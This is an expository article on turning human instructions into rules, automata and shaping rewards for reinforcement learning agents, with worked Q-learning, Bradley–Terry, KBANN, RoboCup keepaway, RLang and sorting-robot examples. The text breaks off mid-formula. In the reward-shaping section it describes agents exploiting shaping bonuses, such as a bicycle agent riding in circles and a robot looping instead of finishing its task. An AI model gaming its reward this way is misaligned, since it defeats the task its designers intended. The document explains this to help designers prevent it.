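# Human instructions in symbolic form for reinforcement learning agents

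## Reinforcement learning, rewards and symbols

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. It may be a robot, a program that plays a video game, or a language model in training. People who want an agent to do a particular task normally have to express what they want in numbers. Either a programmer writes a function that computes the reward, or people judge examples of behaviour and a neural network learns to predict their judgements.

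People mostly tell each other what they want by giving instructions, in speech, text, gestures or written rules, about what to do, avoid or attend to. An instruction takes symbolic form when a person or program turns it into rules, logical formulas or automata (diagrams of stages, with conditions for moving between them) that the learner can use. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces the idea of instructing machines to 1959, when John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker" that would learn from what people told it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) noted that the methods of the time needed millions or billions of interactions and often did badly on tasks only slightly different from those in training. Instructions might replace some of that experience, provided the learner has a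 way to use them.

### States, actions and Q-values

A state is the situation the agent is in, and an action is something it can do there. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. In a sorting task from *Beyond Rewards* (Pradyot, 2012), a thesis on teaching robots by instruction, a robot faces three coloured objects, here balls, and three coloured baskets. It must drop each ball into a basket of the same colour. The reward is +50 for a correct drop, −50 for a wrong one and −1 for every other action, which penalises delay.

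The agent tries to maximise the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 50 two steps away is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 50 = 40.5 now. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates these values from experience. In its simplest version the agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it changes one entry:

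Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, and the learning rate α sets what fraction of that difference the agent adds to the old estimate in each update.

Suppose the robot is holding the last ball, which is red. All entries start at zero, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The robot goes to the red basket and receives −1, so the entry for going there becomes 0 + 0.1 × (−1 + 0 − 0) = −0.1. It then drops the ball and receives 50. This ends the episode, so there is no future reward to add, and the entry for dropping becomes 0.1 × 50 = 5. On the next attempt, the trip to the basket leads to a state with a known value of 5, so its entry rises to −0.1 + 0.1 × (−1 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.1) = 0.26. With many repetitions, the entry for dropping approaches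 50 and the entry for going to the basket approaches −1 + 0.9 × 50 = 44, because the reward for dropping the ball also raises the value of the step before it. To keep discovering rewards, the agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value but occasionally picks one at random, which is called ε-greedy selection.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

A reward function for sorting balls fits on one line, but most things that people care about are harder to specify. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. They instead showed people two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was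 better. A neural network, the reward model, learned to assign rewards that explained the choices, while the agent learned to maximise those rewards.

The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the predicted rewards summed over clips A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

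If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, and the probability that a person prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices more probable. The penalty for a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, which is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. An unexpected choice therefore moves the scores further than an expected one. Christiano and colleagues liken the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability below 0.95 however far apart the scores are.

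The method takes little human effort. Christiano and colleagues needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of a person's time per task, with feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Companies also adopted it as part of chatbot training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference training as one of three main methods for refining a language model, alongside supervised examples and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can verify. Preference training deals largely with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

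The scores themselves are harder to interpret. Adding 10 to both scores in the example leaves the probability at 0.73, since only the difference matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a reward model as a proxy, to be tested on comparisons held back from training, and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute utility. Comparisons also don't record the reasons for a choice. Suppose a rater prefers a clip in which the robot drops a red ball into the red basket to one in which it drops the same ball into the blue basket. The rater may care about matching colours, but the choice fits a preference for the red basket, or for whichever basket is on the left, equally well. Further comparisons can rule these out one by one, but the rater cannot simply state the rule.

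### Propositions, predicates and rules

Stating the rule requires a language whose smallest complete unit is the proposition, a statement that is either true or false in a given state, such as "the robot is carrying a ball". A predicate is a property or relation with variables in place of particular objects, such as carrying(x) or sameColour(x, y). Replacing the variables with objects turns the predicate into a proposition. For example, sameColour(ball1, basket3) is true if ball 1 and basket 3 are the same colour. A relational representation describes a state by its objects and the relations between them. Pradyot described the sorting task this way, with predicates for what the robot carries, where it stands, what colour each thing has and which objects are already in a basket.

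The instruction "put each ball in the basket of its own colour" then becomes a single rule:

for all x and y: ball(x) ∧ basket(y) ∧ sameColour(x, y) → putIn(x, y)

The sign ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if the left side holds, then the right side". Logicians call such a rule first-order because its variables range over objects. The robot has no single action for putting a ball in a basket, so a usable version has two parts:

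carrying(x) ∧ basket(y) ∧ sameColour(x, y) → goTo(y)

carrying(x) ∧ basket(y) ∧ at(y) ∧ sameColour(x, y) → drop

If two baskets are red, the first part recommends both, and the agent has to pick one.

If the robot is given a purple ball, a colour it has never encountered, the rule still applies because it depends only on whether the ball and basket have the same colour. If basket 2 is purple, the recommended action is to go to basket 2. A table of states does not carry over to new colours in this way. With four possible colours there are 4⁶ = 4,096 ways to colour three balls and three baskets, and with five there are 15,625. Even leaving out the arrangements in which some ball has no match, a new colour adds thousands of states whose entries are still at their starting values. When Pradyot replaced one colour with a new one, the performance of a Q-learner with a table fell sharply because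 it had to learn the new states from scratch.

A neural network used in place of the table can apply some of what it learns to similar states, so the comparison with a table slightly overstates the rule's advantage. But the network has to learn from examples that the colours must match, and Pradyot argues that this takes a great many examples in tasks made of objects and relations. Rules built from propositions alone do not solve the problem either, because a rule such as "if carrying a red ball and standing at the red basket, drop it" needs a separate copy for every colour, and someone would have to write a new one for purple.

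### From a sentence to something the agent can use

A rule on paper changes nothing in the robot's behaviour. In 1981 Hayes-Roth and colleagues, whose own program took advice about a card game, set out what has to happen in between. In Pradyot's summary there are five steps:

1. The system requests or receives the advice.
2. It converts the advice into an internal representation.
3. It converts that representation into a usable form.
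4. It integrates the result into what the agent already knows.
5. It judges the value of the advice.

Najar and Chetouani distinguish general advice, which a person can give before learning starts and which contains all the information needed to apply it, from contextual advice, which depends on the moment it is given. "Put each ball in the basket of its own colour" is general advice, while pointing at a basket is contextual. Contextual advice is much easier to give, but the agent must work out which features of the situation made that basket the right one. General advice is harder to give because the person has to foresee the situations that will come up and know what the robot can sense and do.

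Converting an instruction into an internal representation means turning the English sentence into the rule with variables. In many systems a programmer does this by hand. Others use a trained parser or, more recently, a language model.

To use the rule, the robot needs its symbols to be grounded, meaning that each symbol is connected to the observations in which it is true. (Logicians also use "grounding" for a different operation, replacing variables with named objects.) The robot's camera produces pixels, and something has to determine from them whether sameColour(ball1, basket2) is true. The labelling function does this by reporting which propositions are true in the current observation. In a simulator, a programmer can write this function in a few lines because the program already stores the colour and position of every object. On a real robot, the function usually relies on a trained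 image classifier, so it makes mistakes.

Those mistakes limit how far the rule can generalise. The rule covers purple balls only if the labelling function can compare two purples, perhaps under different lamps. Errors also add up. If a condition contains three predicates and the labelling function independently gets each right 95% of the time, all three are right about 86% of the time. Even a correct instruction will then misfire or fail to fire in about one case in seven.

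### Where an instruction enters the learner

Designers can integrate human advice at several points in a reinforcement learning agent. Najar and Chetouani trace the agent's processing from reward to value estimates to policy to decision, and show that researchers have inserted advice at every stage. Designers can also apply advice to the features the agent attends to or add it to the policy's input.

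The most direct way to use an instruction is to let it determine the agent's action. If the rule is to go to the red basket, the agent goes there, whatever its Q-values are. The instruction doesn't change the Q-table, which the agent updates only from what happens next. Bad advice therefore reduces reward while it lasts but doesn't add false estimates to the table. Softer versions narrow the set of actions, or blend the agent's choice with the teacher's and give the agent's more weight as it gains experience.

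A designer can also alter the Q-values. In one scheme that Najar and Chetouani review, the agent uses Q(s, a) + β H(s, a), where H is a learned prediction of how a person would evaluate the action and β shrinks over time. A rule can also supply H. Suppose the table gives 0.30 for the blue basket and 0.26 for the red one, the rule contributes 1 for red, and β is 0.5. The red basket's value rises to 0.76, so the agent prefers it. As β falls towards zero, the agent comes to rely on its own experience instead, which is a crude way of judging the advice.

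Some instructions, such as "Ignore the weight", concern what to look at and name no action. Pradyot formalises these as projections, operations that keep some features of a state and discard the rest, so that (green, heavy, cube, wet) becomes (green, cube). If each of the four features had five possible values, the projection would cut 625 states to 25. This reduction is useful only if the discarded features do not matter; an agent that ignores weight, for example, cannot learn that it drops heavy objects.

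Instructions can also provide the reward, either as a bonus added to an existing reward or as the entire reward. This requires an automatic test of whether the agent has followed the instruction, and a formula can serve as that test when combined with a labelling function. This idea is the basis of reward machines, which are automata that give rewards as the agent completes the stages of a task.

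Finally, the instruction can be part of the policy's input, so that the agent chooses its action based on both the state and the instruction. Luketina and colleagues describe the approach that was common in 2019, in which a neural network turned the sentence and the observation into vectors and computed the action from them. Other agents receive a formula in temporal logic, which expresses statements about sequences of states. One policy can then follow many instructions, including some that were absent from training, but the agent has to learn from experience what the instructions mean.

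### Potential-based reward shaping

The reward needs the most care of these places because it defines the task. Reward shaping adds extra rewards to speed up learning, but a well-known problem is that agents can learn to exploit them. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts the standard case from 1998, in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received extra reward for progress and learned to ride in circles to collect it repeatedly.

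The same problem can arise with the sorting robot. Suppose a designer wants to encourage the colour rule and adds a bonus of 20 whenever the robot arrives at the matching basket with the ball. Going there and dropping the ball is worth −1 + 20 + 0.9 × 50 = 64. Arriving, walking away and arriving again for ever is worth about 95, so the best policy under the new reward is never to drop the ball.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is the discounted change in potential:

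F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be defined directly from the instruction. Let Φ be 20 in states where carrying(x), basket(y), at(y) and sameColour(x, y) all hold for some x and y, and 0 everywhere else. Arriving at the right basket now adds 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18 to the reward, and walking away subtracts 20. Discounted by one step, that penalty is 18, so the loop earns no net bonus. Dropping the ball also subtracts 20, and the whole successful sequence is worth −1 + 18 + 0.9 × (50 − 20) = 44, the same as with no bonus.

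This holds for any potential, by a short argument. Over a sequence of T steps, the extra rewards with their discounts add up to

γᵀ Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. If the final state has potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount depends on where the agent started and not on anything it did. Every Q-value in a state s shifts by the same −Φ(s), the order of the actions stays as it was, and so does the best policy. The condition on final states matters. If an episode could end in states of different potential, the leftover term would reward some endings over others. In tasks that never end, discounting makes the leftover term vanish, as long as the potentials are bounded.

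The guarantee holds even if the potential is wrong, so the best policy stays the same. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), whose potentials come from a model that interprets images, relies on this. A wrong potential can still slow learning, however. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose Q-values start higher by Φ(s). The two also behave identically under ε-greedy selection. For a learner with a table, giving an instruction as a shaping reward is therefore equivalent to giving it as initial Q-values, and a poor potential amounts to a poor first guess, which experience corrects, sometimes slowly. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming the equivalence for neural networks.

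Ng and colleagues showed that, unless one knows more about the task, any added reward that lacks the potential form may change which policy is best. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that its own reward functions, which a language model writes, lack this form, and that bonuses given at every step can favour an agent that puts off finishing the task.

The guarantee also limits what a person can use shaping for. A person can use a potential to give a hint about how to do the task well, such as the colour rule, because the original reward already favours matching colours. They cannot use it to enforce an instruction that the original reward does not support. Someone who tells the robot never to carry glass over the stone floor, for example, may want a different policy from the one that earns the most reward. Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is optimal, so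 that person would have to change the task's reward or constrain the robot's actions.

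## Advice rules for a video game player and simulated soccer players

Richard Maclin and Jude Shavlik were among the first researchers to let a person give written instructions, which they called advice, to a reinforcement learning agent. In their 1994 paper, *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, the agent learns to play a simple video game. A person watches it play and writes a rule in a small programming language when they notice a weakness. A compiler turns the rule into a new part of the neural network that estimates the agent's Q-values. The agent then keeps learning from rewards, which can strengthen, change or gradually erase the rule.

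In *Paper Review #5*, a student's review of the paper, Gustafson (2000) describes a game played on a 7-by-7 grid. The agent tries to collect rewards and avoid obstacles while enemies chase it, and it can also kill enemies. A game ends when an enemy captures the agent or after 500 steps. At each step the agent can move or push in one of four directions, or do nothing. In *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, lecture slides on the paper, Nandivada (2000) explains that the agent's surroundings are divided into sectors, and that the network receives the percentage of each sector that each type of object fills.

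### A rule inside the network

One of the rules, slightly simplified, is:

IF an Enemy IS (Near ∧ West) and an Obstacle IS (Near ∧ North)
THEN MoveEast, then MoveNorth

An agent with an enemy on its left and an obstacle above it should step right and then go up, past the obstacle. A programmer has to define words such as Near and West in terms of the sector percentages before anyone can use them in advice.

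Maclin and Shavlik adapted a method called KBANN, which Towell and Shavlik (1994) describe in full in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*. A neural network has hidden units between its inputs and outputs. Each multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total x into a number between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Mooney and Shavlik (2021) explain in *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement* that KBANN chooses a unit's weights so that its output is near 1 when a rule's conditions hold and near 0 when they do not. In an early test on finding genes in DNA, the method halved the error rate.

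Suppose the rule has its own hidden unit with, for illustration, a weight of 4 on each of the two conditions and a constant of −6. If both conditions hold, the total is 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 and the output is 0.88. If only one holds, the total is −2 and the output is 0.12, so the unit behaves approximately like a logical "and". Another weight, say 2, connects the unit to the network's Q-value estimate for MoveEast. The unit adds 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 to that estimate when both conditions hold and 0.24 when only one does. The agent still picks the action with the highest Q-value, so it follows the advice only if adding 1.76 puts MoveEast ahead of the alternatives.

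The second move needs a memory, because the agent has changed position by then and the conditions may no longer hold. The network therefore also receives some of its own values from the previous step. A second hidden unit turns on if the first was on one step ago and the agent has just moved east, and this unit raises the Q-value of MoveNorth. The language also has loops. In another rule, an agent that is surrounded, with an enemy near and something to the east that it can push, should repeatedly push east and move east until it can no longer push or is no longer surrounded.

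### How experience changes the rule

The agent measures the error in its estimate as in ordinary Q-learning, but with a network in place of a table, the correction goes to the weights. The weight w between the rule's hidden unit and MoveEast changes by

α × error × h

where α is the learning rate and h is the output of the hidden unit. Say the network predicts 3 for moving east, but experience indicates 1, because a second enemy often waits there. The error is −2. With α at 0.1 and h at 0.88, the weight falls by about 0.18, from 2 to 1.82. In a state where only one of the two conditions holds, h is 0.12 and the same error lowers the weight by only 0.02. Bad outcomes thus count against the rule mainly when it applied. If they continue, the weight falls to zero and the rule no longer affects the agent's choices. Nandivada describes this as a way to "wash-out" poor advice.

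Learning can also repair a rule, so the adviser doesn't have to get it exactly right. Mooney and Shavlik point out that KBANN connects a rule's unit to inputs that the rule does not mention, with weights near zero. If one of these inputs helps predict the outcome, its weight grows, which in effect adds a condition to the rule. The agent could learn, for instance, to move east only when there is also no enemy on that side. Learning can likewise weaken a condition that makes no difference.

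The drawback is that the rule is no longer readable after training. Its clear "and" becomes a weighted sum of many inputs, and the person who wrote it can no longer look up what it has become. Mooney and Shavlik list more than a dozen early attempts to convert trained networks back into readable rules. In a 1993 abstract on the publications page of the University of Wisconsin Machine Learning Research Group, Opitz and Shavlik also report that when a KBANN network lacks some of the rules it needs, training can corrupt the others, even correct ones. This is probably because training has to reduce the network's errors by changing the rules that are already there.

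### What advice added in the game

Maclin and Shavlik trained agents for 1,000 episodes, gave them one of four sets of advice, and trained them for another 2,000. Agents in the comparison group trained for 3,000 episodes without advice. Judging by their names, two of the sets concern movement, one the elimination of enemies, and one the situation in which the agent is surrounded. Nandivada reproduces the results:

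| Advice | Average total reward | Enemies captured | Reward objects collected | Actions per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| SimpleMoves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| NonLocalMoves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| ElimEnemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| Surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

Every set of advice raised the total reward, by between 30% and 52%, and the gains were significant at the 99% level. The other columns are better evidence that the agents used the content of the rules. Captures rose most, to almost three times the original figure, among agents with advice on eliminating enemies, and agents with advice for being surrounded survived longest. The extra hidden units might have improved the scores by making the network larger, but that would not explain why the agents with the relevant advice did best on each of these measures.

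Gustafson called the improvements minor and objected that Maclin and Shavlik had not made clear how advice reduces the training an agent needs, since the new units also need training. A gain of 52% seems more than minor, although the agents remained weak players, and the best group lasted an average of 46 actions out of a possible 500. The second objection is fairer. Both groups trained for 3,000 episodes, so this comparison shows better play after equal training but doesn't measure how much training the advice could replace.

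In a second experiment, Maclin and Shavlik gave the advice after 0, 1,000 or 2,000 episodes, and the agents converged to the same level of reward in each case. A person using such a system can therefore watch the agent play for a while and write rules for the mistakes it makes, rather than having to predict them.

Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, also found that a second round of advice could bring further gains, and that their method did better than a naive technique for using advice. In Maclin's 1995 thesis, which used two simulated environments, an agent that received advice and kept learning outperformed both an agent without advice and one that received the advice but did not refine it.

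### From English to a coaching language

In Maclin and Shavlik's system, the adviser had to write code. Ten years after the first paper, Shavlik joined a group that wanted people to give advice in English. *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues, 2004) divides the problem between a program that translates English into a formal language and another that uses the formal statements in a reinforcement learner.

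Their domain was RoboCup, a competition in simulated soccer. It already had a formal language, CLang, in which coaches tell a team what to do. A CLang rule has a condition and a directive. For example, the condition (bowner our {2}) holds when player 2 on "our" team has the ball.

The translator works by replacing phrases. One of their examples is "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10."

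1. The phrase "player N has the ball" becomes a condition, here (bowner our {2}). What remains is "If CONDITION, player 2 should pass to player 10."
2. The phrase "pass to player N" becomes an action, (pass {10}), which leaves "If CONDITION, player 2 should ACTION."
3. The phrase "player N should ACTION" becomes a directive to player 2, which leaves "If CONDITION, DIRECTIVE."
4. The last pattern joins the two parts into a complete rule:

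((bowner our {2}) (do our {2} (pass {10})))

The intermediate labels reduce the number of patterns needed. The third pattern matches any action after "should", so it works for both shooting and holding the ball.

Real sentences are less regular. The CLang version of "No one pass to the goalie" refers to the goalie as player 1 and includes a condition about who has the ball, neither of which appears in the sentence. Another example tells players 9, 10 or 11 what "they" should do with the ball, and the translator has to work out who "they" are. Writing patterns by hand for all such cases is laborious, so the group built SILT, a program that learns them from examples. The researchers trained it on 500 CLang statements that teams had produced for the 2003 coaching competition, along with English versions they wrote themselves.

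In each of ten trials, SILT was trained on 90% of the sentences and tested on the other 10%, a different 10% each time. It translated about a third of the new sentences completely correctly, and most of the rest were mostly correct. Mostly correct translations may not be good enough for advice, because a single wrong player number can send the ball to the wrong player.

### An advice unit for soccer players

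The learning experiments used keepaway, a small part of the soccer game. Three keepers try to keep the ball from two takers in a 20-by-20-metre square. An episode ends when the takers get the ball or it leaves the square. The keepers receive a constant reward for every time step until then, so the value of an action reflects how long they can expect to keep the ball afterwards. Only the keeper with the ball makes a decision, either to hold it or to pass to one of the other two. The takers follow a fixed program and do not learn.

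The keepers learn with Sarsa, which is similar to Q-learning but updates each estimate using the action the agent actually takes next. Their estimates depend on 13 distances and angles between the players and the centre of the square.

Kuhlmann and colleagues left this learner as it was and placed a separate advice unit beside it. At each decision, the unit starts with a value of zero for every action and checks which CLang rules apply. It adds 2.0 to an action for each rule that recommends it and subtracts 2.0 for each rule that advises against it. The keeper then acts on the sum:

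value(s, a) = learned value(s, a) + advice(s, a)

The advice part never changes, but the learned part can compensate for it. Suppose the keeper has accurate learned values of 9 for holding and 10 for passing. A rule in favour of holding adds 2, which raises its total to 11, so the keeper holds. Holding still yields only 9, and at a learning rate of 0.1 each attempt closes a tenth of the gap between the total and 9. After seven attempts the total has dropped to 9.96, and the keeper goes back to passing. The learned value of holding will eventually settle at 7, where it cancels the advice exactly. Kuhlmann and colleagues describe this as the agent "unlearning" the advice.

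For a learner that stores its Q-values in a table, the advice unit therefore has the same effect as starting with values 2.0 higher or lower for certain actions. Potential-based shaping is also equivalent to setting the starting values, but it changes the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, whereas the advice unit can favour one action over another.

The keepers don't have a table, though, and the advice unit uses more information than their 13 numbers contain. Kuhlmann and colleagues count this as an advantage, since people can give advice using information that the learner's inputs lack. It also makes some advice harder to unlearn. One of their rules depends on which quarter of the square each player is in, but the 13 numbers don't determine the quarters, because they would stay the same if all the players rotated around the centre together. The learned part therefore can't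 cancel the rule only where it applies, and can only lower the value of passing across a range of situations with similar numbers.

### Which advice helped the keepers

The researchers tested four pieces of advice. They describe them as "first thoughts" from watching the players train, without much effort to find the best possible rules, which is probably how most people would give advice. Hold Advice, for example, came from noticing that the keepers pass too often early in training. Its condition in CLang is

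(ppos opp {0} 0 0 (arc (pt self) 0 8 0 360))

which means that the number of opponents in a full circle of radius 8 metres around the player is at least 0 and at most 0. The directive tells every keeper to hold the ball when this is true.

For each piece of advice, they ran five trials from different random starting values and compared them with five trials without advice. They measured how long the keepers kept the ball, averaged over 1,000 episodes at a time.

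| Advice | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hold the ball if no opponent is within 8 m | Consistently better than no advice, but no faster learning |
| Quadrant | Pass to a teammate in a different quarter of the square if it contains no opponents | Better than no advice, but no faster learning |
| Lane | Pass to a teammate if no opponent is in the triangle between the two players | Better, by a smaller margin |
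| Edge | Do not pass to a teammate if both players are in the same 5 m strip along the edge | No consistent benefit; one trial appeared to gain |

Edge Advice was meant to prevent passes that roll out of bounds because of noise in the simulator. It was the only rule that advised against an action, so it is unclear whether the learner has trouble with prohibitions in general or whether this one was not very useful.

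The successes are also a little odd, because Hold Advice and Quadrant Advice helped more later in learning than early on. If advice only gave the players a better starting point, it should help most at the beginning. Kuhlmann and colleagues were surprised that the players did not learn faster with Hold Advice. One possible explanation is that the three keepers learn at the same time and adapt to one another, so a team that starts with different habits might settle into a better style of play. A simpler possible explanation for Quadrant Advice is that the rule adds information about position that the keepers' own inputs leave out.

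Keepers with two or more active rules usually did better than keepers with none, but worse than keepers with a single rule. The researchers suggest that the rules cancel each other out. If no opponent is within 8 metres and there is also an open lane to a teammate, Hold Advice adds 2.0 to holding and Lane Advice adds 2.0 to passing, so the difference between the two actions is the same as without advice. A person would resolve the conflict by deciding which rule matters more, but the agent can't do this when every rule has a fixed value of 2.0. Maclin's thesis had reported that the effects of separate pieces of advice add up, and Kuhlmann and colleagues hoped to find a way to achieve the same.

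The researchers tested translation and learning separately. They scored SILT on sentences from the coaching competition and gave the keepers a handful of rules in correct CLang. They reported no experiment in which the keepers received SILT's translations of English sentences, so the results don't show how well the keepers would have coped with the two thirds of sentences that SILT got at least partly wrong. Players in the simulator normally see only a 90-degree cone, but here they could see all around them, so the advice unit always evaluated the rules' conditions correctly.

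### Stating facts about the world in RLang

Both systems accept statements about what to do in a given situation. People also know things about a task that are not recommendations, such as that lava burns or that a wall blocks movement. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues (2023), in *RLang*, designed a language for giving agents this kind of knowledge as well as action advice. An RLang program can name parts of the state, define propositions and goals, suggest or rule out actions, predict the effect of an action, and state what reward it brings. One of their examples keeps an agent out of lava:

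```
ActionRestriction dont_get_burned:
    if (position + [0, 1]) in lava_locations:
        Restrict up
```

If the square above the agent contains lava, the program removes "up" from the agent's options. A similar statement about effects might be that moving left reduces the agent's x-coordinate by 1 and its reward by 0.1.

A program doesn't have to cover everything. When the agent looks up something the program leaves out, it gets the answer "unknown" and has to learn from experience. The language also doesn't specify how a learner should use the information. Maclin and Shavlik's rules made sense only as additions to a particular kind of network, whereas the RLang software produces descriptions that different algorithms can use in different ways.

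Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues tried this in Lava-Gap, a grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into lava. Each move fails one third of the time. An agent that starts with no knowledge typically falls into the lava many times before it learns to avoid it. The researchers wrote a short program that described how moves and walls work and gave a reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for lava.

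Before its first step, the agent calculated a table of Q-values from this description by repeatedly applying the usual update to the described world instead of the real one. If γ is 0.9, a move onto the goal starts at 1, a move that leaves one more step to go starts at 0.9, a move into lava starts at −1, and anything unknown starts at 0. The agent then switched to ordinary Q-learning. The agent with the program earned high rewards early in training, well before the agent without it.

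The program was inaccurate because it described moves as if they always succeeded. The starting values therefore ignored the chance that a move next to the lava might go wrong, but they were good enough, and learning could correct the rest. The information again enters the learner as initial Q-values. Here, though, the person didn't have to know the best action in any square, because the agent worked out the route from a few facts the person stated.

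This depends on the task being small enough for the agent to calculate a value for every state. In Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft has to land gently, the researchers instead supplied a policy. The agent mixed it with its own policy, and the researchers reduced the supplied policy's share during training. The agent did clearly better than one that learned from scratch. But the supplied policy specifies when to fire each engine, with numerical thresholds for speed and angle, so its writer has to know roughly how to land the craft. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, a supplied policy of a few lines nearly solved the task by itself, which left the agent little to learn. The policy accelerates left when the car is rolling left and right otherwise, and it scored −119 on average, where −110 counts as solved.

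Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues want RLang to be accessible to people who don't write learning algorithms. The programs are fairly easy to read, but writing one from scratch requires knowing how the state is stored. In their version of Minecraft, for example, the agent's position is the first two numbers of a long list, and its inventory starts at number 250. An expert can prepare a vocabulary that other people can use without knowing how the names are defined. It may include image classifiers that determine whether a proposition is true.

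The researchers planned to translate English into RLang, which can express much more than the commands and goals that most earlier translators handled. The vocabulary would still limit what people could say. Someone has to define lava_locations before the sentence "stay away from the lava" can affect the agent.

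## A sorting robot that generalises from pointing gestures

Someone who points at the red basket while a robot is holding a red ball tells it where to go, but not that the matching colours are the reason. In *Integrating Human Instructions and Reinforcement Learners* (2012), Pradyot, Manimaran and colleagues described a system that learns a general rule from a few such gestures. They tested it on the task with three coloured balls and three coloured baskets. Pradyot's thesis describes the same system and adds a physical robot.

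A gesture can also have more than one meaning. In one of Pradyot's examples, someone is looking for the key to a cupboard, and a friend points at a heavy paperweight on a table. The friend may mean "break the lock with that" or "look for the key over there". The system stores both kinds of meaning for every gesture and decides later which to use.

### Two readings of one gesture

If a person points at ball 3, the robot can read this as "go to ball 3". This is an action instruction. The robot can also read it as "pay attention to ball 3 and ignore the other objects", which is a feature instruction. Pradyot calls them π-instructions and Φ-instructions, after the two parts of this formula for the agent's policy:

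π(s, a) = G(Φ(s), a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The function Φ transforms the state, for example by discarding some of its features, and G uses the result to assign a probability to each action.

An action instruction has the form I_π(s) = a. It sets π(s, a) to 1, so the agent takes action a. A feature instruction has the form

I_Φ(s) = ρ_D′(s), with D′ ⊆ D

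where D is the full set of features and ρ_D′ is the projection that keeps only the features in D′. For "ball 3", Pradyot and colleagues keep five features: whether the robot is carrying something, what it is carrying, where it is, the colour of ball 3, and whether ball 3 is already in a basket.

This makes the problem much smaller. With four possible colours, the full description allows up to 4⁶ × 2³ × 6 × 4 = 786,432 combinations of the colours of six things, whether each ball is in a basket, the robot's six possible locations, and the four possibilities for what it carries (one of the balls or nothing). The projection leaves 4 × 2 × 6 × 4 = 192. An agent can learn what to do in 192 states much faster, but it has to learn by trial and error, because a feature instruction doesn't name an action.

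### What each kind of instruction can do alone

The group had already tested the two kinds separately. In *Instructing a Reinforcement Learner* (2011), an agent moves objects along a 15-foot path with a slope. It can carry an object in one arm or both, or push it, and the best method depends on the object's shape and weight and on the slope. Occasionally a teacher names the best method. At other times the agent can look up the three most similar states in which it received an instruction and copy the answer, but only if a similar state is close enough and the agent's own Q-values have not yet settled.

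This agent needed about 2,000 episodes to reach a level of performance that took an ordinary Q-learner more than 10,000. The Q-learner followed the same instructions, so the difference came from this agent also applying each instruction to similar states.

For feature instructions, the group used a game in which the agent must fetch a diamond from a room with eight adversaries. Six wander at random. Of the other two, one chases and delays the agent, and the other takes the diamond back. These roles change every episode, and the instruction tells the agent which two adversaries to watch. Agents with such instructions finished in fewer steps than an agent that had practised in a separate training world and had to infer the roles from the adversaries' behaviour. They still outperformed it in test episodes without instructions.

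In the carrying task, similar states have similar numbers. The best way to move a 9-pound sphere, for example, is usually also the best way to move a 10-pound one. In the sorting task, the right action depends on whether two colours match, so the agent needs a model that can express relations between objects.

### Formulas with weights

Pradyot used Markov logic networks, which Richardson and Domingos introduced in *Markov Logic Networks* in 2006. In ordinary first-order logic, a situation that breaks a rule is impossible. A Markov logic network instead gives every formula a weight, and breaking a formula with a positive weight only makes a situation less probable. A higher weight lowers the probability more.

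Formally, the network is a set of pairs (Fᵢ, wᵢ), each with a formula and its weight. Let x be a complete description of a situation, which says of every proposition whether it is true or false. Its probability is

P(x) = (1/Z) exp( Σ wᵢ nᵢ(x) )

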